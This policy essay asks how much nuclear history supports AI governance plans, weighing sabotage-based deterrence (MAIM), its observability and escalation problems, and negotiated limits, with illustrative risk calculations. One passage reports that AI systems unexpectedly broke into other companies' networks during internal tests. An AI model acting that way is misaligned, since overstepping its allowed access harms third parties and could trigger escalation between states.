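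The result also depends on treating the years as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In the most extreme case, a system repeats its first outcome every time, so 1,000 successes are no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao also found, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures show that outcomes don't come in long streaks, whereas a perfect record might be one lucky streak.

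### Replacing an old system with a better one

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*) used the method to ask what an assessor must believe before an old system's record can count as evidence that its replacement is reliable. Their typical case is a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which has to act only on certain occasions, called demands. The assessor states how confident they are that the old system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands, and how confident they are that the new one is no worse.

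| Confidence in the old system | Confidence that the new one is no worse | Worst-case chance that the new one fails on its first demand |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the assessor has a 1% doubt about the old system and a 10% doubt about the comparison. In the worst case these doubts never overlap, so there is an 11% chance that the new system fails every time. Removing all doubt about the old system lowers that chance only to 10%, while removing all doubt about the comparison lowers it to 1%. Most of the worst-case risk of an AI regime would therefore remain even if historians settled every argument about the Cold War.

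Tests of the new system help much more. In the first case, ten successful tests reduce the worst-case risk from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. More tests cannot reduce it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system was any safer than that. Even ten realistic tests of an AI regime would be hard to stage, but they could be more useful than further study of the nuclear one.

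Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing an old system's range of likely failure rates for a new system, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is at least as good. This looks cautious, but it can understate the risk that remains after testing, because a new system that improves on a terrible one may still be bad, and a bad system can pass tests that would quickly expose a terrible one. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure rate after 100,000 successful tests is about three times what reusing the old range gives.

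A better record for the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes a company that has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company is 95% confident that the car will be at least as safe there. At first, each mile without a death in the first city raises the worst-case confidence in the car's safety in the second. After about 460 million miles, further miles without a death lower it.

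This happens because the company hasn't said when its 5% doubt would apply. In the worst case, the car is less safe in the second city exactly when it is exceptionally safe in the first, perhaps because of something only the first city has. A better record in the first city makes this more likely. Similarly, if nuclear peace was exceptionally secure because everyone could picture a burnt city, then evidence of that security is also evidence that an AI regime would lack its cause.

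To avoid this problem, the company would need evidence that the second city is at least as safe as the first, however safe the first is. Engineers sometimes have such evidence, as when they add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, because the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. But no AI plan simply adds a safeguard to nuclear deterrence. An international safety standard, IEC 61508, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system. An AI regime, however, would change both the system and the conditions a great deal.

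Planners can limit the damage from a mistaken comparison with what Strigini (2025) calls a "backup" argument, a weaker claim they can make with more confidence. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a regime would fail in no more than one in 1,000 confrontations must still allow for a worst-case risk of about 10% that it fails in the first. If they are also 99% sure that it would fail in no more than one in ten, the worst case falls to about 2%. The second claim needs its own evidence, because one mistake could undermine both claims if both rely on the nuclear record.

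### The case for and against the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz looked for works that set out to draw such lessons, and many of the lessons are about what would fail, so the number of works doesn't show how much support there is for copying nuclear policy.

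The works agree on many of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. AI is mostly software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. There has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Some also point out that there is only one nuclear history to learn from.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons criticises, among others, the comparison with the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. A 2024 report to the US Congress recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers, but a race would leave it less.

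Gibbons also compares the US president, who alone can order an American nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, whose decisions could eventually harm millions. Gibbons thinks the analogy is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But much of the harm from an AI model would come later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear history has nothing like the public release of a powerful capability. A regime that worked by influencing a few national leaders may therefore have little effect on many of the people who could cause harm with AI.

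The best case for the analogy is that it can be useful without providing a model to copy. Hatz describes three such uses.

- **Concepts.** Theories of deterrence and arms races help people describe how AI competition works, including where it differs. One model in the review combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. It suggests that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
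- **Warnings.** Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Toby Ord concludes that an AI developer shouldn't leave safety research until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind.
- **Ambition.** In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The proposals failed, but they make it easier to discuss equally bold ideas for AI.

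Hatz adds that policymakers already use the analogy, so researchers should keep examining it. This is a good defence, although warnings also need the two cases to be similar in some way. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control partly because it seemed to lock in American dominance. That is a lesson for AI only if today's rivals would react the same way. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for treating nuclear survival as a reason to trust a plan than for treating nuclear history as a warning, because mistaken reassurance could make planners rely on a bad idea, while a mistaken warning could make them drop a good one.

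### Calculating the credit

Someone who does want to count nuclear survival in a plan's favour can multiply three chances:

Credit passed on = chance the nuclear regime was robust × chance the AI plan copies the feature responsible × chance that feature works for AI

The second and third chances each assume that the earlier conditions hold. All the numbers are illustrative. The first chance is 0.67, the probability that someone who began with even odds between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 1% would give the lower risk after the long peace. The second is 0.5, which might suit a plan that copies only threats, if there is a 50% chance that threats kept the peace. The third is 0.3. Multiplying them gives about 0.10, so about a tenth of the credit passes to the AI regime.

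Suppose someone is 60% confident in the AI plan without any nuclear credit and would be 95% confident with full credit. If a tenth of the credit passes, their confidence rises by a tenth of the 35-point gap, or 3.5 points, to about 63.5%.

| Case | Credit passed on | Confidence in the AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.10 | 63.5% |
| The nuclear regime was certainly robust | 0.15 | 65% |
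| The plan certainly copies the right feature | 0.20 | 67% |
| The feature certainly works for AI | 0.34 | 72% |
| 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.68 | 84% |

The smallest factor, here the chance that the feature works for AI, matters most because it has the most room to improve. Certainty about it would add about eight points to the starting result, while certainty about the nuclear regime would add less than two. A large rise in confidence requires high values for all three factors.

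One factor can also rise while the other falls, as happened with the self-driving car. New evidence of how much leaders feared the bomb might raise the chance that the nuclear regime was robust from 0.67 to 0.95. If the same evidence lowers the chance that the feature works for AI from 0.3 to 0.2, the credit falls slightly.

The formula also overstates the credit because it leaves out the possibility that the nuclear record lowers confidence in the plan. There is a 16.5% chance (0.33 × 0.5) that the nuclear regime was not robust and the plan copies its main feature. If learning this would reduce confidence in the plan from 60% to 40%, overall confidence falls to 60.2%, which removes nearly all the credit from the nuclear record.

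Finally, the 60% must not already include credit from the nuclear record. People who have spent years thinking about nuclear strategy may find a plan plausible partly because something similar seemed to work before. If their confidence would have been 50% without that history, the same credit should raise it to about 54.5%. Starting from 60% counts the nuclear record twice and overstates their confidence by nine points. They can check for this by listing their reasons for the 60%, crossing out any that depend on nuclear survival, and re-estimating from the rest.

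## If deterrence gets the credit: judging AI deterrence by sabotage

If deterrence kept the nuclear peace, that supports Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more than any other AI plan. Its supporters want rivals to hold back for fear of the response, as nuclear powers do. But MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before the event its supporters fear, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. That difference limits how much we can learn about MAIM from the nuclear record.

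### What MAIM threatens

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want to deter states from trying to become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives a hypothetical example in which China has overtaken American labs and is close to having AI that improves itself.

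In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why rivals wouldn't wait to see how such a bid turned out. If the leading state kept control of its superintelligence, it could develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces. If it lost control, every country would be in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Each generation could help to build a better one, so a lead of a few months might become too large for anyone to close.

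The threat is to disable the project before it gets that far. Possible responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage of a training run, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts low on the ladder gives its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out such threats, because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most labs have lax security, and only a few suppliers make the best hardware.

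The plan also includes measures to keep these threats from escalating. Governments would discuss which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival could read as preparation for a bid. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.

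### A forecast or a design?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance, so threats of sabotage are likely even if nobody plans a regime around them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that such a regime may be the default. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether MAIM was a forecast of what states will do or advice about what they should do. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that it was both, and conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The forecast is that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and will have reason to threaten to do so. The advice is to keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

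If the forecast is right, the MAIM proposal deserves neither credit for the threats nor blame for the danger they create. It should be judged by whether the measures it would add, such as talks about red lines, an agreed escalation ladder and inspections, would make an already dangerous standoff safer.

We can also check a forecast against events. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two "barely controlled" AI races in June 2026, one between companies and one between superpowers, and wrote that the only constraints on them were "financial and physical". If so, fear of sabotage wasn't yet holding anyone back. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because governments would keep some threats and most sabotage secret.

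Talk of sabotage became more open that summer. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AI that matches people at most tasks could shape competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, then called on the US government to consider "diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures", according to Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that the options included strikes on Chinese data centres, and that Stokes wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike. It also reports his admission that for decades the government had not organised itself to obtain technical secrets by spying.

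This gives the forecast some support, since Stokes arrived at much the same threats that Hendrycks and his co-authors had predicted. But a think-tank report isn't government policy, and threats are the easier part of MAIM. The reaction was also hostile. The arms analyst William Hartung warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers, and the Chinese-language article said that technological competition is no reason for war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until attitudes change, most of the world would see a state that sabotaged a data centre as the aggressor.

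### Which features of nuclear deterrence does MAIM share?

People who credit deterrence with the nuclear peace usually have particular features of nuclear deterrence in mind. MAIM has some of these features only in a weaker form and lacks others.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Present in MAIM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | Missile launches and explosions | Progress inside a research project | Partly |
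| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, or some earlier step | Weakly |
| Near-certain response | Surviving forces can destroy the attacker | Sabotage may fail or only cause delay | Weakly |
| Response comes after the attack | Yes | No, sabotage comes before the feared event | No |
| Can last for decades | Yes, so far | Its authors hope for some years | No |

### Seeing the project in time

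Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's greatest weakness is that states can see little of each other's AI research. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies can track a rival's chips, computing power and data centres, but these may be poor guides to how close the rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

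Intelligence agencies could therefore see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. They could also miss a new design that let China reach superintelligence with few outward signs. Arnold adds that they would have to watch many labs at once, and that a breakthrough could come faster than they could interpret it. Spying good enough to show how close a rival is to superintelligence would also reveal how to catch up, so each side has a strong reason to keep the other's spies out.

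Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections to improve it. This is fair, but good intelligence matters more in a regime where states attack on suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. That time helps only if analysts recognise the recursion soon after it starts.

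Inspections may also be hard to get. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out a circularity. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a precise threat against a project until inspections show them what it is doing. A state might therefore have to threaten more visible targets, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with the spying that states already do, and expect inspections to follow once both sides see the danger.

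Nuclear warning systems made mistakes too, as Petrov's false alarm showed. But the doubt rarely lasted long, because real missiles would soon have appeared on radar or exploded. A data centre can look suspicious for months without outsiders learning what is happening inside it.

### Where the red line is

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do what the other side fears without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. The state making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out. Finally, the rival must stand to lose more from the threatened response than it would gain by crossing the line, and it must take those losses and gains into account.

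He doubts that a recursion meets the first three conditions. By the time AI systems do all the research, the rival may be very close to a decisive advantage. AI systems are also likely to take over the work gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at dangerous abilities, has other problems. A model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after its main training.

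Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far.

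The grid is a weaker precedent than it looks. Its survival doesn't prove that deterrence worked either, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. The threat is also vague in a different way. If the grid failed, everyone would know that something serious had happened and would be unsure only about the American response. Under MAIM, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened at all. A government that believed its researchers were still in charge could see a warning attack as unprovoked.

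Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor, and states would have more time to respond to a violation. But states would have to give up more of the benefits of AI, and they seem unlikely to accept such a line without an agreement.

### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works partly because retaliation is almost certain to succeed once a state launches it. Sabotage is much less reliable. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last undamaged copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

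In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country threatened with sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than risk such a strike.

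Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier raised another problem. A state that gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt to build it uses resources worth 5. If the only penalty is losing the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of success. If successful sabotage also brings a punishment that sets the state back by 50, a chance of about 63% is enough to deter it. Punishment makes deterrence easier, but attacks on targets beyond the project are also more likely to start a war.

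Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it pressed on despite warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time, but it claims much less than people claim for nuclear deterrence, which they credit with preventing nuclear war altogether.

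### Acting before the feared event

Second-strike capability let nuclear leaders wait when they were unsure, because enough of their weapons would survive an attack for them to strike back. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack, leaving its rivals with no threat to make. He therefore argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near paranoia.

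Arnold describes how a government could attack first because it expects an attack if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. The rival can reason in the same way, so each side's fear could increase the other's. This resembles the danger Waltz saw when each side could disarm the other with one strike, but the parallel isn't exact. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article asked why sabotaging a rival's AI project would stop that rival from sabotaging yours. Usually it wouldn't, since a country that has lost a data centre still has its hackers and missiles. A state therefore gains little by striking merely to avoid being struck. Its main incentive is to strike before the rival's project matures, and that incentive grows as the project advances.

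Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM should not be judged by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, where the aim was to prevent a capability rather than punish its use. That comparison is closer, but it isn't very comforting. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, and by the following spring the United States was at war with Iran.

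In Waltz's terms, MAIM is partly defence, because sabotage would mainly make the rival's project fail rather than punish the rival for trying. To that extent, MAIM is less like the threat that Waltz credited with keeping the peace than its name suggests.

MAIM's defenders also say that the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. But people may see sabotage where there was none. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. If a system did this to a Chinese lab during a period of tension, the lab's government could easily mistake the accident for the first rung of the escalation ladder.

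A standoff between two AI powers also leaves out states with weak AI programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Threats against such a country's own AI projects would do little to restrain it, because it has few to lose.

### The opposite lesson from the Cold War

Some strategists draw the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Each would also disperse, hide and strengthen its data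 centres, much as the nuclear powers protected their missiles.

MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while these critics want them to be able to survive an attack. The critics' proposal is closer to nuclear second-strike capability. But missiles on submarines let a state retaliate but not win, whereas a well-protected AI project might let it win. Protecting the project could therefore frighten a rival more than leaving it exposed.

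The disagreement depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields years before others, so no single advance would let one state dominate. In that case resilience would be enough, and states would have little reason to attack a data centre. If a recursion could turn a small lead into dominance within months, rivals would have a much stronger motive for sabotage. But they would also have less time to detect the project and agree on what they had seen, which would make MAIM harder to operate just when it was most needed.

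### A regime for a few years

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that any such regime is likely to be temporary because AI is a "moving target". Better chips and algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less equipment. Advanced AI could also help developers repair weaknesses in their software until cyberattacks no longer worked. States could then threaten only missile strikes, at the point when a mistake about what a data centre contains would be most dangerous.

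Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that during a long standoff, rivals might train their AI systems to outwit a powerful enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. But a standoff could leave more time to learn how to control advanced AI and to reach agreements. They don't know which effect would be larger, and they are undecided about whether states should try deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the time limit, and hope that MAIM will hold "for some years", until states can move to a regime whose stability they can verify. Its value therefore depends on what states do with that time. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that arms-control talks are slow, and that nuclear weapons developed over decades while AI is changing rapidly. By the time negotiators finish an agreement, it could cover systems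 that developers no longer use.

### Two routes to failure

The two intelligence mistakes Arnold describes, attacking a harmless project and missing a dangerous one, lead to different disasters. Hellman's method of multiplying the probabilities of the steps can show which mistake deserves more attention. Nobody has data for these steps, so the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

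The false-alarm route ends in nuclear war. Suppose that states wrongly suspect a bid for dominance once every two years, and sabotage the project in a fifth of those cases. The victim answers 30% of these attacks with military force, and 10% of those responses lead to nuclear war:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year.

The missed-project route ends with one state dominating the others or losing control of its AI. Suppose that some state makes a bid once every five years, that its rivals fail to detect 30% of bids in time, and that half of the undetected bids succeed in producing superintelligence:

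0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3% a year.

The second route has no close nuclear counterpart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb earlier than American intelligence expected, but the surprise didn't let Moscow dominate the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. And nobody could overlook a nuclear attack. So even if nuclear deterrence had been perfectly safe, we would learn almost nothing from it about how often states would miss a dangerous AI project.

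| Illustrative change | False alarm, per year | Missed project, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3% | 3% |
| Better intelligence: rivals miss 10% of bids | 0.3% | 1% |
| Quicker attacks: states sabotage 60% of false alarms and miss 10% of bids | 0.9% | 1% |
| Threats deter most bids: one every 20 years | 0.3% | 0.75% |
| Threats drive bids into hiding: two every five years, with 60% missed | 0.3% | 12% |

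Attacking on weaker evidence lowers the risk of missing a project but raises the other risk, while better intelligence makes missed projects less likely without this drawback. The last row matters most for MAIM's critics, because it shows what could happen if threats led states to hide and rush their projects. The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. Halving or doubling every input gives a range of 0.02% to 4.8% for the first route and 0.4% to 24% for the second.

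These two routes leave out the case where MAIM works as planned and a state detects a real bid. With the starting values, this happens 0.14 times a year (0.2 × 0.7). If states sabotage all of these projects and the chances of escalation are the same as before, this adds 0.42 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war, more than the false alarms add.

Sabotage may also fail. If half of the detected projects survive it, and half of the survivors succeed, the chance of a successful bid rises by 3.5 percentage points to 6.5% a year, along with a 0.72% risk of nuclear war. Without sabotage, the same number of bids would carry a 10% chance of a success each year. So sabotage would prevent about five successful bids for every nuclear war it caused.

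That trade looks poor to anyone who thinks a nuclear war would be much worse than a rival's success. It looks much better if the threat also discourages bids. With half as many bids, the chance of a successful one falls to about 3.3% a year and the risk of nuclear war to about 0.5%. The regime then prevents about 13 successful bids for every war. MAIM's defenders therefore need to show that threats would deter states, because the case is much weaker if states have to keep carrying them out.

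Even a short standoff could be risky. Counting only the original two routes, the chance of some failure is about 15% over five years and 63% over 30. Before relying on MAIM, governments could replace some of the illustrative inputs with measurements. For example, they could give intelligence analysts realistic files on a mix of ordinary AI projects and simulated recursions, then count how many harmless projects the analysts would have sabotaged and how many dangerous ones they missed.

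### If deterrence did keep the nuclear peace

If historians proved that deterrence prevented nuclear war, how much that supported MAIM would depend on why deterrence worked. If states hold back whenever someone threatens them with a serious loss, the record supports MAIM, which relies on the same kind of threat. If leaders held back because they pictured their cities burning, the record gives MAIM little support, because losing a data centre is much less frightening. If they held back because each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, the record favours making AI projects resilient, whereas MAIM would keep them vulnerable to sabotage.

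Even if deterrence certainly worked, the credit calculation shows that little of the credit might pass to MAIM. Suppose there is a 20% chance that MAIM copies the feature responsible and a 40% chance that the feature works for AI. Then 8% of the credit passes. If full credit would raise someone's confidence in MAIM from 60% to 95%, this share would raise it to about 63%. All these numbers are illustrative, as before.

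The record could also lower their confidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that second-strike capability was responsible for the nuclear peace, and that learning this would cut their confidence in MAIM by ten points. The average loss is five points, which more than cancels the gain and leaves them at about 58%. So the more certain someone is that secure retaliation kept the nuclear peace, as Mazarr believes, the less confident they should be in MAIM.

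Even if deterrence deserves all the credit for seventy-seven years without nuclear war, those years provide very little evidence that states can detect dangerous AI projects, agree on when to act and stop an exchange of sabotage before it becomes a war. Hendrycks and Khoja could accept this with little damage to their argument, since they say that it rests on the features of AI and that they compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence to help explain it. If so, MAIM's supporters should defend it with evidence that states can do these three things.

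## If norms and institutions get the credit: judging negotiated AI limits

Rival states can try to agree on limits instead of threatening each other. If norms and institutions kept the nuclear peace, the record supports shared rules about what states may build, inspections to check that they comply, direct communication between leaders, and habits of restraint that hold in a crisis. The AI proposals closest to these measures are incident channels and verified limits on training. How much credit the nuclear versions deserve for the peace depends partly on whether they existed when the danger was greatest.

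### When the nuclear institutions appeared

| Year | Institution | Years after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes | 8 |
| 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 14 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests | 14 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970 | 19 |
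| 1987 | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (INF), with on-site inspections | 38 |

The superpowers went through the Korean War, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis with no hotline and no test ban. The IAEA existed during the last two crises, but it had no authority over the superpowers' arsenals. So these institutions can't explain the first 14 years without nuclear war.

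Norms and institutions could still explain much of what followed. By the same 95% standard as before, 14 years without nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 19%, so the world may have been lucky until 1963 and safer afterwards. If, for illustration, the new institutions cut the risk from 5% a year to 0.5%, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be 36%. If they made no difference and the risk was 1% throughout, it would be 46%, only about 1.3 times as high. The Cuban crisis may also have made leaders both more careful and more willing to sign treaties.

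The NPT mainly limited how many states have nuclear weapons, which is different from stopping those states from using them. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Today's nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 25 would make 300, though most of those pairs would not be enemies. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues in Asterisk that most countries that could have built the bomb decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. He compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and credits the restraint to alliances, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and perhaps above all a norm against acquiring the weapons.

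Robichaud tells people who want to govern AI not to despair if the first rules are weak. Nuclear rules became much stricter after India's test in 1974, and again after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. But this tightening took about three decades. Even a 19-year wait, the time between the first Soviet test and the NPT, would last until 2045. If the technologists who warned in July 2026 that they might soon automate AI research are right, there may not be time to strengthen weak rules.

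The incident channel is the AI proposal that most closely copies a nuclear institution, the hotline, but the hotline probably accounts for only a small part of the nuclear record. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 67% chance that the nuclear regime was robust, a 10% chance that the hotline was a main reason, and a 70% chance that a similar channel would work for AI. By the earlier formula, less than 5% of the credit carries over to the AI channel. Still, a channel costs little and does little harm if it fails, as long as nobody was relying on it. Limits on training would cost far more, so governments need better evidence before accepting them.

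### How firm the nuclear taboo is

In Robichaud's account, the taboo on using nuclear weapons began to emerge as people learned in detail what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leaders who saw what nuclear war would involve often recoiled. But as late as 1955, President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By the Vietnam War, according to Tannenwald, American leaders felt they could not use them that way. Treaties then helped to make the norm explicit, starting with a 1967 agreement that eventually covered all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

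Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) tested how firmly the American public holds the norm against using nuclear weapons in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They asked people to imagine a war in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, losing another 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. More than half preferred the bomb, and about 59% said they would approve of using it. Approval was about as high when the bomb would kill two million civilians.

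Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), after running their own version of the experiment. They argued that most Americans do think it wrong to target civilians, and that fewer people support such a strike when the survey makes them think about law and ethics. In a real crisis, military lawyers, allies and opponents in Congress would probably remind people of the norm against targeting civilians, but a president could also spend weeks telling the public how many soldiers the bomb would save.

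In the survey's scenario, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain the answers. But the public doesn't decide whether to launch. A taboo among officials could keep them from presenting the option to the president, and this survey would not detect it. The survey does cast doubt on the idea that voters would punish a president who broke the taboo to save American lives, which is when a president would be most tempted to break it.

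### What an AI norm could form around

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but states have sometimes banned a weapon without waiting for a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there, and a 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Governments gave up little by accepting these bans, though, because they had other ways to do the same job. Giving up the most powerful AI systems could mean forgoing medical advances, economic growth and military strength.

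One possible focus is human control over weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The idea is simple and popular, and each government has its own reasons to want it.

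It is much harder to tell whether anyone has broken this norm than whether anyone has set off a nuclear weapon, because an officer who approves every target an AI system recommends is still, in some sense, involved. People were involved at every step of the 2026 scare over a Chinese ship, yet a chatbot's error nearly caused an armed boarding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

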